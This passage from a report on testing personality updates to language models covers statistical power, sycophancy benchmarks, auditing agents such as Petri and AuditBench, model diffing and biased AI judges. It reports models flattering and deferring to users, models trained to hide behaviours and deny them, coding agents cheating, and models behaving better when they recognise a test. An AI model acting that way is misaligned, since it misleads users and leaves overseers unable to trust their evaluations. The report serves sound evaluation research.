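The standard deviation is therefore 0.359, and the standard error with n questions is 0.359/√n, or 1.6 percentage points with 500 questions. The 3-point loss is 1.87 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 6.1. A test of this size would detect a true 3-point loss only 46% of the time.

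For an 80% chance of detecting the loss, it has to equal 2.8 standard errors, which requires

n = (2.8 × 0.359 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,125 questions.

If each model answered different questions, the per-question variances of their scores would add up to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337, and the company would need about 2,900 questions for each model. Pairing requires far fewer questions because most are either easy for both models or hard for both, and that shared difficulty cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's.

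Many popular tests are much smaller. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so at the same rate of flips its standard error would be 2.8 points. It could reliably detect only losses of about 8 points or more.

"No significant loss" is also a poor rule for release, because a smaller test is easier to pass. A better rule is to release only if the test rules out a loss larger than some limit. Suppose the update has done no harm, but by chance 6.5% of answers change from right to wrong and another 6.5% from wrong to right. The company would need about 900 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a limit of 3 percentage points, and about 2,000 with a limit of 2.

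Testing combinations takes even more data. If the flips in the two contexts were unrelated, the company would need about 2,250 questions to detect that distress adds 3 points to the loss, because the noise in both differences adds up.

Asking each question many times helps detect behaviour that happens only some of the time, but it doesn't replace having more questions. If a model gives in to the user in 20% of its replies, taking only its most likely reply can hide this completely, so Gupta's team sampled 20 replies per question. Those 20 replies are not independent, however. If the correlation between them is 0.5, treating them as independent makes the standard error 3.2 times too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, cites corrections of about that size and makes them automatically.

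### Sycophancy benchmarks

Several new benchmarks would test a personality update better than a standard exam would. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) presents nine open models with eight versions of the same situation. One version is neutral, and the others each add a cue, such as confidence, a request for reassurance, emotional pressure or an instruction to judge independently. Requests for reassurance and emotional pressure often made the models more sycophantic.

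The sensitivity score is the share of pairs of versions in which the model's behaviour differs. If a model sides with the user in four of the eight versions, its behaviour differs in 16 of the 28 pairs, and it scores 0.57. A model that always sides with the user scores 0, so a low score is good only if the model also has a low rate of sycophancy under the neutral version.

The Pander Score measures smaller shifts. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) calculated it for 18 models. Language models estimate how strongly the user seems to believe a claim and how strongly the reply supports it. The score is the slope of the reply's support against the user's belief, on a log-odds scale, multiplied by 100. A model with a score of 20 that expresses 50% belief to a user at 50% would express about 60% to a user at 88%. The score could detect a warm model that hedges a correction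 without endorsing the mistake.

In ordinary conversation, scores for current flagship models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users set a task that took the claim for granted, every model scored higher, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19. A company that tests only conversation could miss this increase. In conversation, every model also scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on prompts written by Gemini 3 Flash, although the models' ranking hardly changed. Scores for an old model and a new one are therefore comparable only if both answer the same prompts.

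These tests are all short, whereas *SPINE* (2026) pressures the model for up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. This is closer to how people argue, but the old and new models no longer receive identical messages after the first turn, so the comparison is noisier.

### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that invents test situations, so it can test for problems that a benchmark's creators didn't think of. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the user and simulates the tools while another scores the resulting conversation. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and connected it to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

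*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such agents succeed, using 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. A more capable agent would probably do better.

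The results for personality are more encouraging than the average. The agent reliably found flattery through chat alone, because flattery shows up in everyday replies. Deference to the user's opinions was harder to find: the agent caught it in only 17 of 64 runs through chat alone, and in 41 with access to conversations from Petri. An auditing agent could therefore easily miss a model that has stopped correcting users, though it would probably notice one that flatters them.

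Agents are less useful for measuring how much a behaviour has changed. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, gave Petri's auditor extra material while it tested coding agents. Records of the target model's past behaviour raised one average score for cheating from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of the effect remained when the auditor saw only a summary of the benchmark the records came from. For sycophancy, giving the auditor real code cut the odds of a higher score by about 70% for one auditor-target pair and more than tripled them for another. The three judge models agreed only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.63 to 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement).

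*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that Petri's absolute scores are unstable but its relative scores are informative. Ten reruns were enough to separate ordinary models from versions with their safeguards removed, but a warmer tone is a much subtler change. The company should therefore keep the auditor, judge and instructions fixed, rerun the old model alongside the new one, and use Petri mainly to find problems to test properly.

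### Comparing replies and internals

Comparing the two models' replies to ordinary messages can also reveal unexpected changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) does this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, then the system groups similar differences and summarises each group.

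A language model can also report patterns that don't exist. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) addresses this by testing each proposed difference on new replies. If a second model can use the description to tell which model wrote a reply, the difference is probably real. After a warmth update, though, the most obvious findings will be sympathetic openings and contractions. Someone has to set these aside and look for changes the company did not intend.

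A company could do the same with its own users' messages, if its privacy rules allow it, to test the new model on requests people actually make. But the user in a recorded conversation was responding to the old model and might have answered a warmer reply differently, so the test is realistic only for the new model's next reply. Most real messages also have no answer key, so replaying them is better for finding changes in behaviour than losses of accuracy.

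Developers can also examine a model's internals. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes networks that learn a common set of features for two models and pick out those found in only one, so developers don't have to know in advance what to look for. Persona vectors need a named trait, but they can screen the training data before training starts. Internal measurements may also reveal changes that don't show in a model's replies. In Kaplan's experiment, these measurements shifted steadily as the share of harmful training data grew, even while reasoning kept the model's answers almost unchanged.

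In *AuditBench*, however, tools that read or altered the model's activations helped less than the best tools that only used its outputs. A shift inside the model is a reason to test further, but it doesn't by itself show that users will get worse answers.

### Judges that tone might sway

Most of these tools use a language model to grade the replies, and such judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The judge in *SyPS* matched human labels on 86.4% of replies (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73). In the SycEval audit, kappa was 0.70 between the judge and the majority of annotators, and 0.63 between the annotators.

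Judges can still err more in one direction than the other. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared a judge with people on 73 replies. The judge never called an acceptable reply sycophantic, but it missed three of the nine that people considered sycophantic. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. The human raters also disagreed about severity, with an average kappa of only 0.21 on a five-point scale. A better questionnaire might help, such as the one validated in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026).

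Kaplan argues that a judge's biases matter little when it compares two versions of a model, because they affect both versions and cancel out. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' replies, and a personality update changes their tone, which might sway the judge. Suppose 30% of the old model's replies are sycophantic and the judge misses a third of them, so it reports 20%. The new, warmer model's true rate is 40%, but its tactful wording leads the judge to miss half, so it again reports 20% and the test doesn't detect the 10-point increase.

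It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that several language models preferred flattering answers much more than people did, which makes some bias likely. Asking more questions would make the measurement more precise but would not remove this bias. In Kaplan's study, the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the random variation, so more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

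The best protection is to have people label a sample of each model's replies, without knowing which model wrote them, and use those labels to estimate the judge's error rate for each model. For factual questions, the judge can extract the answer and a program can compare it with the key. Botas and colleagues used two judges from different companies and discarded replies whose two scores differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduces noise, but in a warmth test the discarded replies might include the comforting half-truths the company most needs to find.

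### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Comparing the old and new models may still reveal a change in behaviour if both are equally good at detecting tests. If the new model is better at detecting them, the company could mistake that for an improvement in behaviour.

Kaplan checked whether his most test-like questions gave different results and found no sign that they did, though he could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the scenarios more realistic. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and surrounding software, which helps in testing personality because the system prompt often sets it. But changes made for realism can also alter the result. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor a real codebase, one average score for cheating fell from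 4.8 to 1.3. The company should therefore finish making such changes before it tests either the old model or the new one.

A question about the capital of France that includes a false belief is particularly easy to recognise as a test. Replayed messages are much harder to tell from actual use because real users wrote them.

### What it would cost

Running the questions is cheap. With 1,125 questions in four versions, four personalities and three models, the company needs 54,000 answers. Running everything twice makes that 108,000 answers, or 54 million tokens at 500 tokens each. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $540, and the judge would add a cost of a similar order. Long conversations and coding tasks cost far more per item.

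People's time costs more. If three people each label 500 replies at two minutes per reply, they need 50 hours in total. The same-data control may be the largest expense, because it means repeating part of the training. A company can afford this for a light round of SFT, but for a long RL run it might train the control only when the warm model has failed a test and the company needs to know why.

### Applying the plan to the three releases

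The sycophancy score would probably have revealed the problem with the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had measured it on the finished model, not just on each change separately. An auditing agent would probably also have detected the flattery. Mathematics and coding questions would not have helped. If users' memory profiles made the problem worse, only tests that included such profiles would have shown that effect.

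The fixed threshold might have mattered even more. OpenAI said it was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that this work was not part of its release process. When the favourable numbers conflicted with the testers' unease, staff had no rule for deciding which should prevail. If a sycophancy test could not block a release, staff might have treated its result as just one more to weigh against users' approval.

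None of the four scores would have caught ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, because a reply that calls a software bug a goblin can still be accurate, well calibrated, free of flattery and consistent with its instructions. Comparing replies from before and after the update could have caught the habit, but only with a large sample. If one ordinary reply in 2,000 mentioned a goblin before the update, a 175% increase would raise the expected number in 1,000 replies from 0.5 to 1.4, too small a change to notice. In 50,000 replies, the expected number would rise from 25 to 69.

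Testing each personality separately would have made the problem much easier to see. At the same assumed starting rate, Nerdy's 78-fold excess in GPT-5.4 works out to 39 mentions in 1,000 replies. A tester might still have dismissed them as the playfulness OpenAI had asked for. OpenAI would also have had to compare successive versions without the Nerdy prompt to discover that the habit was spreading.

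Anthropic's first evaluations were too narrow to show the damage from Claude Code's length limits. Short factual questions would not have shown it either, because a limit on text between tool calls has no effect on a task without tools. The company needed many long coding tasks. If the 3% drop was a loss of 3 percentage points, and flips were as common as in the worked example, it would have taken about 1,125 tasks to detect the drop reliably.

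The plan would have been less help with Claude Code's other two problems. Anthropic knowingly accepted a small loss of capability when it cut the default reasoning effort, so a threshold would have stopped that change only if it had been smaller than that loss. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so no set of questions asked in quick succession would have triggered it. Human reviewers and automated software tests also missed it. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the faulty code and the related repositories, the tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.
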